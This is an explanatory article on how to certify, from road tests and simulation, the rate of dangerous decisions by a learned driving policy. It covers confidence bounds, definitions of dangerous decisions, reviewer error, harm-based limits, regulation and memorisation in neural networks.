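# Certifying how often a learned driving policy makes dangerous decisions, from road tests and simulation

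## What a certificate of driving safety would have to say

A learned driving policy is a neural network, or a system built around one, that chooses how a car moves. Engineers train it on recorded and simulated driving, which produces a very large set of numbers that no inspector can read as rules. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, observe that nobody can yet prove such a design correct, despite intense research, so evidence from operation matters more than it did for older software. To gather that evidence, assessors let the car drive on the road or in a simulator, count how often it does something dangerous, and work out how high the true frequency could still be. Industrial standards for conventional safety-critical systems already include this kind of statistical evaluation. A certificate of driving safety is a written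 claim based on such a test, and its value depends on how precisely the assessor words it.

### The system under test

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software in the company's driverless taxis. A learned component combines input from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a picture of the objects around the car. A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle that leaves the lane clear but may still be a reason to turn round. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The full-size models are too large to run on board, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. An assessor has to test the smaller models, because they are the ones that drive the car.

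Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law before the car acts on it, and blocks those that fail. The chipmaker NVIDIA runs a classical driving stack in parallel with its learned one to provide redundancy and guardrails. Other firms rely more on a single network from sensor to steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this reliance introduces risks, though Waymo competes with those firms.

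Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the general pattern as doer, checker and fallback. The doer proposes a movement, the checker evaluates the proposal, and a selector passes it on, rejects it or switches to a fallback that brings the car into a state of minimal risk. A road test measures only the car's resulting behaviour. It does not record a dangerous proposal that the checker stops, but it does record the danger the checker creates if it brakes hard on a clear motorway for no reason. The event rate is therefore a property of the whole system, so for the purposes of a test, the learned driving policy is the trained network together with the fixed software around it.

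The requirement that the policy be fixed is hard to meet. Waymo writes that a great driver "is not static", and it retrains its models on awkward moments found by its monitoring. The usual statistical methods assume what Zhao and colleagues call a "finalised" vehicle in unchanging conditions. They suggest that these methods might still be applied across small updates if a safety subsystem without machine learning keeps the whole car's failure rate so far below the learned core's that changes in the core barely affect it. They call this only a first approximation, because retraining also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. The argument is weaker still for a design like Waymo's, where the checking subsystem also uses machine learning.

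### The parts of the claim

A certificate would have to state, with a specified level of confidence, that a particular software version makes dangerous decisions at a rate below a set limit in a particular operating domain. The operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which the developer intends the system to drive. A dangerous decision is one that creates unacceptable risk under a written rule, whether or not a crash follows.

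Suppose a developer drives version 5.2 of a policy for 30,000 miles on dry city streets by day, records no dangerous decisions, and obtains a certificate stating with 95% confidence that version 5.2 makes fewer than one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles in those conditions. If the certificate didn't name the version, the developer could use it to ship a retrained version 5.3, even though a different network drove the test miles. If it didn't define a dangerous decision, one tester could count collisions and another every near miss, and their rates couldn't be compared. If it didn't state a limit on the rate, the reader would learn only that the car drove 30,000 miles without a dangerous decision, which would usually happen whether it made one every 200,000 miles or one every million. If it didn't state a confidence level, the developer could claim the same limit after 3,000 miles without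 a dangerous decision, a test that a car exactly at the limit would pass about three times in four.

Leaving out the operating domain does the most damage, because the mileage calculation doesn't reveal the omission. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) points out that the mileage needed to claim a given rate at a given confidence is the same whether the car only follows another vehicle or deals with mixed traffic. A developer who is allowed to omit the domain will collect the miles where driving is easiest. Salako and Muhammad's example of a well-labelled record is narrow, covering software version 5.2 at a signalised urban intersection, in dry daytime conditions, at 10 to 15 metres per second.

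The same form of claim underlies ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards caused by the limits of a working system rather than by a broken part. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, where the event is braking without cause. The test starts by assuming that the system brakes without cause more often than the accepted rate. The system passes only if a result this good would be improbable if that assumption were true.

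### Exposure and the sample

An event rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of driving observed. The unit of exposure can change how two records compare. Suppose a policy makes 12 dangerous decisions in 60,000 miles of motorway driving at 60 miles an hour, and 12 in 60,000 miles of city driving at 15 miles an hour. The rates per mile are equal, but the motorway rate per hour is four times as high because the same distance took 1,000 hours on the motorway and 4,000 in the city.

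Driving exposure can be measured in continuous units, such as miles or hours, or in discrete ones, such as trips, encounters or single decisions. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain that this choice determines which statistical model applies and how the tester should collect the data. If the unit is a single decision, the tester must also define what counts as one. Salako and Muhammad count each time the monitor evaluates a proposed movement, not each camera frame or lidar scan used in the evaluation.

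A test can include only a sample of the driving that the certificate covers. The operating domain lists the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separate the domain from the distribution of situations within it, and describe ordinary test mileage as a random draw from that distribution. This description holds only if the test driving matches real use. A test fleet that parks during rush hour stays inside its domain but samples a milder mix of situations than its customers will meet.

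The standard calculations also require cases to be independent and identically distributed. This means the tester draws each case separately from the same unchanging source, so that, once the source is known, one case gives no information about another. Driving fits this assumption badly, and Salako and Muhammad call it "only approximate, at best". In their made-up log, six successive rulings follow the distance to one tracked object as it shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. An assessor who counts these as six separate cases, when they are roughly one encounter, overstates how much the test has covered. Updating the software mid-test or moving to new roads also breaks the assumption. Zhao and colleagues, in 2025, still regard the simple models as a useful approximation in practice, so there is reason to check how much a result depends on them.

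Even a perfect sample is subject to luck. A car that errs on average once in 10,000 miles will sometimes finish 20,000 without an error, so the observed rate alone proves little. The assessor instead reports an upper confidence bound, calculated from the test data. If the test were repeated many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most a stated share of the tests, usually 5%. The car passes if the bound is at or below the limit. The formulas come with the mileage calculation.

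### What 95% confidence means

In classical statistics, when a test ends without failures, "95% confidence that the rate is below the limit" means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the miles driven would be at most 5% (Zhao et al., 2020). Most readers will take it to mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe enough, but that chance also depends on how common bad cars are among those submitted for testing, which the percentage does not measure.

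The share of certified software versions that exceed the limit depends on the mix of versions tested as well as on the test. Suppose 1,000 versions take a test that a version just above the limit passes 5% of the time. If 900 of them are just above the limit and 100 are so far below it that they almost always pass, about 45 bad versions and 100 good ones receive certificates. Nearly a third of the certified versions are then over the limit, even though the test worked as specified. With 500 of each, the same test would give a share of about 5%.

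Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, tried to prevent this confusion. He asked whether one can say that an interval already computed holds the true value with the stated probability, and wrote, "The answer is obviously in the negative." *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes this passage and distinguishes the procedure, which covers the true value in a fixed share of repetitions, from a single interval, which either covers it or does not. Its simplest example is a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger, the procedure reports the whole number line; otherwise it reports an empty interval. The procedure covers the true value half the time, but anyone who sees a particular result knows for certain whether that interval does.

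*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the same misreading among 25 common ones. It adds a condition that matters for cars: the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including assumptions about how the tester collected and selected the data. Expertise seems to help less than one would hope. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group.

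There is some dispute over whether a confidence level can apply to a single test result. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) proposes to read confidence as a forecast of whether the interval covers the truth, made with whatever information the statistician has. For the 1,000 versions above, a forecaster who knew the mixture would give a different number from one who did not, so the proposal does not turn the test result alone into the chance that a car is safe. Calculating that chance requires Bayesian probability, which starts from a view of the car before the test. After a clean test, one can conclude that either the rate is within the bound or something improbable has happened, which is close to a remark by the statistician Arthur Bowley, who doubted Neyman's method when it was new.

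### The average and the single situation

A certified rate is an average. Betschinske and colleagues call the average risk that a system poses to society macroscopic, and the risk in a particular scene or scenario microscopic. The two are connected by a weighted sum, which Zhao and colleagues write out in their 2025 paper. The failure rate in each kind of situation is multiplied by that situation's share of driving, and the results are added.

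An average limit can hide a high rate of dangerous decisions in a rare situation. Suppose the limit is one dangerous decision per 10,000 encounters with other road users. The car makes one per 500 encounters with emergency vehicles, which are 2% of the total, and one per 100,000 in the rest. A million encounters then yield about 50 dangerous decisions, or one in 20,000. That is half the limit, although the rate near emergency vehicles is 20 times the limit. If the same car drives near a hospital, where emergency vehicles make up 10% of encounters, the average rises to about one in 4,800 and the car fails, even though its software, its permitted conditions and its behaviour in each situation are unchanged. A certificate that uses an average limit therefore has to state the mix of situations it assumes, and a regulator particularly concerned about emergency vehicles needs a separate limit for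 them.

### Finding faults and estimating their frequency

Developers test mainly to find faults to fix, and they are right to look where faults are likely. Waymo, for example, simulates rare and violent manoeuvres, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a motorway, before they occur on the road. Software engineers call this debug testing and contrast it with acceptance testing, which estimates how often the finished product will fail in use. Acceptance testing needs cases in the same proportions as in real use, which debug testing usually ignores.

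Repairing many faults can therefore leave the failure rate almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing hundreds of these improves safety less than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. Testing every type of situation on a list does not give a failure rate either.

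Targeted search may not even remove more risk than random mileage. Zhao and colleagues consider a single fault confined to one type of situation, with scenario tests spread evenly over all types. With 100 types, each receives 1% of the tests. If the faulty type makes up 0.1% of real driving, it comes up ten times as often in the scenario tests as in random mileage; if it makes up 20%, it comes up 20 times as often in random mileage. Random mileage can also reveal faults, and an assessor who knows how often each situation occurs can weight the results of targeted tests to estimate the rate of dangerous decisions. But repairing a fault produces a new version of the policy, and the certificate has to apply to the version that will drive.

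To get that certificate, an assessor first defines a dangerous decision and sets a limit on how often the policy may make one. The assessor then chooses the data. Large networks can memorise their training examples, which rules out some evidence but not all. The assessor next calculates the bound from test miles and runs the test so that the stated confidence holds. Earlier evidence and simulation may reduce the mileage, once someone has established how simulated failures and near misses relate to real crashes. The bound then has to hold for new software and new places, where the deployed fleet's record can test it again.

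## Define a dangerous decision and set the limit

An assessor can define a dangerous decision by its outcome, by a written rule, by a simulation of what would have happened next, or by the judgement of people who watch the recording. These definitions give different counts for the same drive. Suppose a car runs a red light at an empty junction, and later a safety driver (an employee who sits at the wheel during tests) brakes just before the car reaches a pedestrian. The car never crashes, but most people would say it made two dangerous decisions.

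### Counting crashes

Testers need a threshold for which crashes to count. They seldom argue over whether a crash happened, because it leaves physical evidence, but crashes vary in severity. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 crashes on US public roads in which automation was engaged and estimated that only 22% were of the kind a person would typically report to the police (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). If one developer counts every scrape and another counts only police-reportable crashes, their rates could differ by a factor of four or five even if their cars drive equally well.

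Crash counts include crashes that the policy did nothing to cause, such as when another driver hits the car while it waits at a light. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway. Nothing the car does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying off the road.

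The dangerous decisions that a crash count misses are a bigger problem. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a hazard as a temporary state of the road, such as a car braking ahead. If the automated car overlooks the hazard, a crash is likely but not certain, because the car ahead may speed up again. A crash count does not distinguish that lucky escape from a correct response. It also misses dangerous behaviour that rarely ends in a collision. In May and June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis because they could drive onto flooded roads, and nearly 3,900 because they could enter closed motorway construction zones and keep going.

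A safety driver also prevents crashes, so some developers count disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over because the car was about to cause an accident. Disengagements are more frequent than crashes, so a test yields more data. Easy routes keep this count low, as they do any other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that near-accidents and accidents stay in proportion in rare, difficult cases, a question covered later in the comparison of near misses with crashes. The count also depends on the safety driver. A nervous driver takes over when the car would have avoided an accident on its own, and an inattentive one misses a bad decision that happens to end well.

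### Breaking a formal rule

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, which develops driving systems, propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to counting outcomes. RSS is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It formalises five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

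For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case. The front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes at b_min. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

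*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies the formula to drone recordings of German motorways, with a response time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front. If both cars travel at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, the formula gives 16.7 + 0.9 + 78.9 − 48.2, or about 48 metres. This is close to the 50 metres given by a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. The study used that rule to choose its braking value.

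Another driver can create a short gap by cutting in, so a short gap alone does not count as a dangerous decision. Under RSS, this situation is dangerous and requires a proper response. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a, and after that it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. A tester can count each failure to respond this way as a dangerous decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds properly will never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max.

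This definition counts bad decisions even when luck makes them harmless. A car that tailgates for a mile breaks the rule whether or not the car ahead brakes. But the count depends heavily on the parameters. If the response time in the motorway example is 1.0 second instead of 0.6, the safe distance rises from 48 to 72 metres, and a car that keeps 60 metres now counts as dangerous. If the rule allows for a front car that can stop instantly, the distance is about 97 metres, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Mobileye wants regulators to set these values.

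RSS also flags many situations in which a car could still avoid a crash. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical test scenarios, therefore replaces the RSS distances with ones based on the vehicles' physical limits. For a certificate, the caution of RSS may be acceptable, because a car that regularly needs emergency braking to avoid a crash has created a risk even if the brakes always work.

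The formula covers only distances between road users. Running the red light at the empty junction breaches no safe distance, because there is no other car to measure to, and driving into a flood doesn't breach one either. A tester therefore also needs written rules for traffic law and for places the car must not enter. The distances should come from a source other than the car's own perception, because if the car fails to detect a cyclist, its log will contain no cyclist and no breach.

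### Reconstructing what an intervention prevented

When a person or system intervenes, the recording shows what happened after the intervention, but the tester needs to know what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad explain how to label such cases, using the example of a safety monitor that either allows a proposed movement or intervenes. The tester first writes down a safety condition that doesn't depend on the monitor's own score. The monitor should intervene if continuing with the proposed movement would violate that condition, and should otherwise allow it.

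If no intervention changes what happens next, the tester can use the later recording to label the movement safe or unsafe. If the monitor does intervene, a safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so the tester has to use the data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened if the movement had gone ahead. The paper's made-up log includes both cases in six rulings, which span about half a second, judging by how fast the gap to the tracked object closes. The monitor allows the first movement, and the later recording confirms that this was correct. It intervenes on the next three, and reconstruction shows that two of these interventions were necessary and the third was a false alarm. The monitor then allows two more movements, and the recording shows that the first was safe and the second was not. A crash count might have missed both the false alarm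 and the unsafe movement.

The same procedure works for a safety driver's takeover. Engineers simulate the next few seconds without the driver's input and check whether the car would have hit anything. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work on public-road data that did this and also modelled how other road users might have reacted differently. They warn that such a simulation depends on its model and may not settle whether the car would have hit anything. If the simulated pedestrian jumps back but the real one would have frozen, the tester records a dangerous decision as safe.

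Reconstruction removes the effect of the intervention but not the effect of other luck, such as an empty junction. If engineers replay the red-light decision with the junction empty, as it was, the simulated car crosses safely. They can instead replay it many times with the junction's normal traffic, which gives a probability of collision, such as three in 100 runs. The written rule then has to state what probability makes a decision dangerous. This decision would be dangerous under a threshold of 1% but not under one of 5%.

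### Asking reviewers

People can recognise dangers that no one wrote into a rule, such as a car blocking an ambulance. Salako and Muhammad cite a large US field trial of warning systems in connected cars, in which the vehicles recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts reviewed the records and noted the road layout, manoeuvre, lighting and weather. Each case counted as a valid alert, a false alert, a missed alert or correct silence.

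If software selects clips by looking for hard braking, reviewers will never see the cases where the car should have braked and didn't. Reviewers may also judge a decision less harshly when they know it caused no harm, which makes the count depend partly on luck again. A tester can reduce this effect by stopping each clip at the moment of the decision and by not telling reviewers how many more events would make the car fail.

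The correct decision can sometimes be fixed before the car drives. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) did this in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one set of scenarios, the gap between two parked cars is narrowed in steps until it is closed. The measured gap, not the car's behaviour, determines whether the right decision is to pass or to stop. The usual CARLA score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, was a poor guide to these decisions. On the blocked widths, one driving system that hit the obstacle in all 12 runs averaged 52.2 points, while three systems that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

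Bulat and colleagues' work also shows the risk of using another driver as the standard. In a different set of scenarios, with a vending machine jutting into the lane, the simulator's rule-based expert hit the machine in every run, although there was always room to pass. If the researchers had used the expert to decide which gaps were passable, they would have labelled all of them blocked. Labels based on measurements also depend on convention. The simulated car is 1.84 metres wide, but the researchers require 2.30 metres to allow for mirrors and a margin. They therefore label a gap of 2.07 metres blocked, although one system drove through it three times without touching anything.

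No single definition covers the two incidents in the opening example and the flooded road. A workable rule could count an event if the car fails to make the proper RSS response, breaks a listed traffic or access rule, or would have crashed without an intervention in more than a stated share of simulated runs. Reviewers would apply that rule rather than their own sense of danger. The assessor would fix its wording before the test, because otherwise a developer with one event too many would have a strong reason to argue that it didn't count.

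### When reviewers miss half

The earlier certificate set a limit of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles, based on a test of 30,000 miles without one. A car exactly at the limit makes three on average over that distance, so it has about a 5% chance of passing if reviewers catch every one. If reviewers have only a 50% chance of catching each one, they find 1.5 on average, and the car's chance of passing rises to about 22%. A car with twice the permitted rate would then have about a 5% chance of passing. The test therefore supports a limit of only one per 5,000 miles, and the developer would need 60,000 miles with no detected dangerous decisions to support the original limit.

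This correction requires the assessor to know the miss rate, which they can estimate by mixing clips of known dangerous decisions into the review queue. If reviewers catch 50 out of 100, the best estimate of the share they catch is a half, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 41%. The assessor would then multiply the bound by about 2.4 instead of 2. The rate of recorded events and the share that reviewers catch are both estimates, and either could be wrong. When a safety claim multiplies two estimates, Betschinske and colleagues describe adding their chances of error. Two statements at 95% confidence therefore support a combined claim at 90% or more, and an assessor who wants 95% overall can make each statement at 97.5%.

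The inserted clips have to be as hard to judge as the real events. If the clips show obvious red-light violations by day, but the real failures involve pedestrians half hidden at night, reviewers will miss more real events than estimated. Independent double review has a similar weakness. If two reviewers find 12 events each and agree on 6, a standard calculation gives 24 events in total (12 × 12 ÷ 6), of which both reviewers missed 6. This assumes that an event missed by one reviewer is no more likely to be missed by the other. Two people watching the same dark video will tend to miss the same events, so the true total will be higher.

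Reviewers can also label safe decisions dangerous. These errors make the car look worse than it is, so they don't weaken a certificate, but they can cause a good car to fail certification.

### When the record omits the type of failure

A log can give an accurate count of failures but omit their type, which the assessor also needs. Salako and Muhammad study such records. The monitor's failures are either false alarms, where it stops a safe movement, or missed hazards, where it lets a dangerous one through. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable view of the software that is consistent with the few beliefs an assessor can justify. Even this caution doesn't always compensate for not knowing the failure types.

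In the paper's illustrative example, the assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in 9 billion rulings, and then collects correct rulings until reaching 95% confidence in a chosen bound. As long as the monitor doesn't fail, a log without failure types supports the same conclusion as a log with them. If the monitor fails once, after about 900 billion correct rulings, confidence drops. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure calculates that roughly another 10 billion correct rulings will restore it. An assessor who knows the type, and can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, needs about 10 trillion, or 1,000 times as many. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of correct rulings is enough.

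The last result arises because the least favourable view can include the assumption that a sufficiently reliable monitor never raises a false alarm and that its rare failures are all missed hazards. Under that assumption, a single false alarm shows that the monitor is unreliable. An assessor whose log says only "one failure" cannot draw that conclusion, because the failure might have been a missed hazard. The vague log therefore leads to the more optimistic claim, even though the assessor made the most cautious choice at every step.

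When the types of failure are unknown, an assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest result. With two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each. It is simpler to record the type at the time. Salako and Muhammad assume that the labels are correct, so an assessor has to allow separately for events that reviewers miss.

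### Converting miles into decisions

A limit per mile becomes a much smaller number when expressed per decision. A car at 30 miles an hour takes 120 seconds to drive a mile. If the policy makes ten decisions a second, it makes 1,200 in a mile and 1.2 billion in a million miles. One dangerous decision per million miles is therefore about 8 per 10 billion decisions. The limit of one per 10,000 miles is about 8 per 100 million.

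A high accuracy figure can be very poor on this scale. In Salako and Muhammad's example, one log of 50,000 rulings contains two false alarms and two missed hazards, so the monitor is right 99.992% of the time. At ten rulings a second and 30 miles an hour, 50,000 rulings take 83 minutes and cover about 42 miles, so the monitor fails about once every ten miles.

The conversion between decisions and miles changes with speed. At 60 miles an hour a mile contains 600 decisions, so a fixed limit per decision allows half as many events per mile as in the city. A tester could also record 20 seconds of tailgating as one event or as 200. By RSS's convention, a dangerous situation begins at the first moment of an unbroken dangerous period. If the certificate counts each such period once, the limit should be per mile or per encounter, and the number of decisions is useful mainly for comparison with figures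 from machine learning.

### From accepted harm to a limit

The limit on dangerous decisions should follow from how much harm the public is prepared to accept. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards from a working system, gives an example of the calculation. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, set it out as

accepted rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

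The permitted rate of hazardous behaviour, which for a learned policy means dangerous decisions, is the accepted rate of harm divided by the product of three probabilities. The first is exposure, which here means the probability that someone is in a position to be hurt when the behaviour occurs, rather than the amount of driving observed. The second is the probability that neither the car nor any person then averts the accident, and the third is the probability that the result is as severe as the harm in question.

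Suppose a regulator accepts at most one serious injury per 10 million miles. Suppose also that someone is in the way in 20% of dangerous decisions, nobody averts the accident in 10% of those cases, and 5% of the resulting accidents cause a serious injury. Then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, so one dangerous decision in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, and the policy may make at most one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles.

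The accepted rate of harm is a political choice, and ISO 21448 lists several principles for making it. For instance, a new system might have to be at least as safe as existing ones, or prevent more harm than it causes. In the standard's emergency-braking example, the system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer calculates that rate from national traffic statistics and can add a safety factor. Most unnecessary braking doesn't lead to a collision, which makes the comparison strict, but the chain of probabilities can correct for that. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is also lenient in one way, because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision in the statistics.

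The ISO example treats the three probabilities as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that for automated driving they depend on the system under test. Exposure depends on the routes the system selects. In their example, sheets of ice fall from a lorry, and a car that uses motorways more often will spend more time behind lorries. Control also depends on the policy, because in a driverless car the system itself has to brake or swerve after its first mistake. Severity depends on the car's speed at impact. According to Popov and colleagues, severe injuries become likely in collisions between cars above about 15 metres a second.

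If a new version of the policy chooses busier streets and exposure rises from 20% to 40%, the limit falls from one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles to one per 20,000. If the new version also drives slowly enough to halve the chance of serious injury, the limit returns to one per 10,000. An assessor who keeps the old limit after an update assumes that neither exposure nor the chance of serious injury has changed.

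Putze and colleagues also point out that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, while several can lead to the same injury. The ice can hit a car that follows the lorry too closely, or a car that swerves badly to avoid it. The regulator has to add up the injury rates from all these behaviours. Suppose the policy in the illustration also brakes without cause once in 4,000 miles, and one such event in 5,000 leads to a serious injury. That causes one serious injury per 20 million miles, half of what the regulator accepts. The limit for all other dangerous decisions then drops from one per 10,000 miles to one per 20,000. Splitting the total requires a list of every behaviour that can cause the injury, and nobody can be sure the list is complete.

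The three probabilities are also estimates, and Betschinske and colleagues note that the ISO calculation ignores their uncertainty. If the share of dangerous decisions that cause a serious injury could be as high as one in 500 instead of one in 1,000, a cautious assessor would halve the limit before starting the test.

### What approval rules require

Approval rules set few numerical limits, and the rules discussed here do not require a manufacturer to prove with a stated level of confidence that it meets one. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, comes closest. As adopted in 2022, it gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, which at 30 miles an hour means one death per 300 million miles. A manufacturer may use other measures if it can justify them. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for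 safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act gives no event rate, so to test a policy against this standard statistically, an assessor would first have to decide how often a careful and competent driver makes a dangerous decision.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448. German rules accept compliance with that standard as sufficient evidence of a state-of-the-art safety assessment. But Putze and colleagues found that the standard's binding clauses on risk evaluation and validation do not require anyone to quantify risk. The formulas for harm and test mileage are in its informative (non-binding) annexes, so a manufacturer can comply by assessing risk qualitatively.

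The United States is still writing its performance standards for automated vehicles. In 2026 the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), listed a rulemaking on them in the federal agenda published through the Office of Management and Budget. The agency would first ask for public comment on how to assess automated vehicles. It then expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them in objective, practicable and repeatable ways. NHTSA says this is the first attempt anywhere to write standards for automated driving that meet the strict objectivity requirements of US vehicle safety law. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew AV STEP, an earlier proposal for a voluntary programme, in June. In July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with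 an affiliate of the engineering body SAE to develop performance standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants to finish the requirements before the current presidential term ends. His aim, Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, is that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". A repeatable test can provide that certainty about the test result, but not about how often the car will fail on the road. If the requirement is to stop for a school bus in each of 20 track tests, a car that fails to stop for one bus in ten has a 12% chance of meeting it, even if the tests are a fair sample of real encounters.

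## Choose data that can support a bound: memorisation and held-out tests

The developer's training data can't support a bound on the rate of dangerous decisions, even if the dataset is large and the policy performs well on it, because a large network can get every training example right by memorising it. The assessor needs a held-out test, which uses data that played no part in training, tuning or choosing the policy. Neither memorisation nor the size of the network affects the validity of a bound from such a test.

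### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained image classifiers on the result. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The classifiers were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks (they scan an image for local patterns), and plain networks with one or three hidden layers. Each had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers also trained the larger Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They didn't retune the training procedure for the random labels.

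The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly, without the usual measures against memorisation.

| Network and data | True labels: training images | True labels: new images | Random labels: training images | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
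| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Guessing gets 10% right on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing useful for new images. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The same network can therefore learn a real pattern and memorise the exceptions to it.

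Measures against memorisation, called regularisation, helped less than expected. They include weight decay (pulling the weights towards zero), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and random cropping of the images. Cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception's accuracy on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%, and the full set of measures raised Inception V3's from 59.80% to 77.84%. But even with dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random training labels. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels at all with weight decay. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, likewise found that well-tuned dropout can limit how well a network fits noise without harming what it learns from real data.

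Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can assign any labels to n different examples of d numbers each. Their construction reduces each example to a single number and places a threshold just below each of these numbers. Then, from the lowest threshold up, it sets one weight per threshold to correct the output for the example just above it. Each CIFAR-10 image, as cropped for the experiment, contains 2,352 numbers, so 102,352 weights are enough to memorise all 50,000 labels. The networks in the experiment had more than ten times as many.

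### What a perfect training record proves

The two small Inception networks in the table have the same design, and both classify every training image correctly. On new images, one is right 86% of the time and the other does no better than guessing, a difference that can't be predicted from their training accuracy. Similarly, a driving policy that makes the right decision in each of 50,000 recorded encounters may have learned to drive or may have memorised the encounters.

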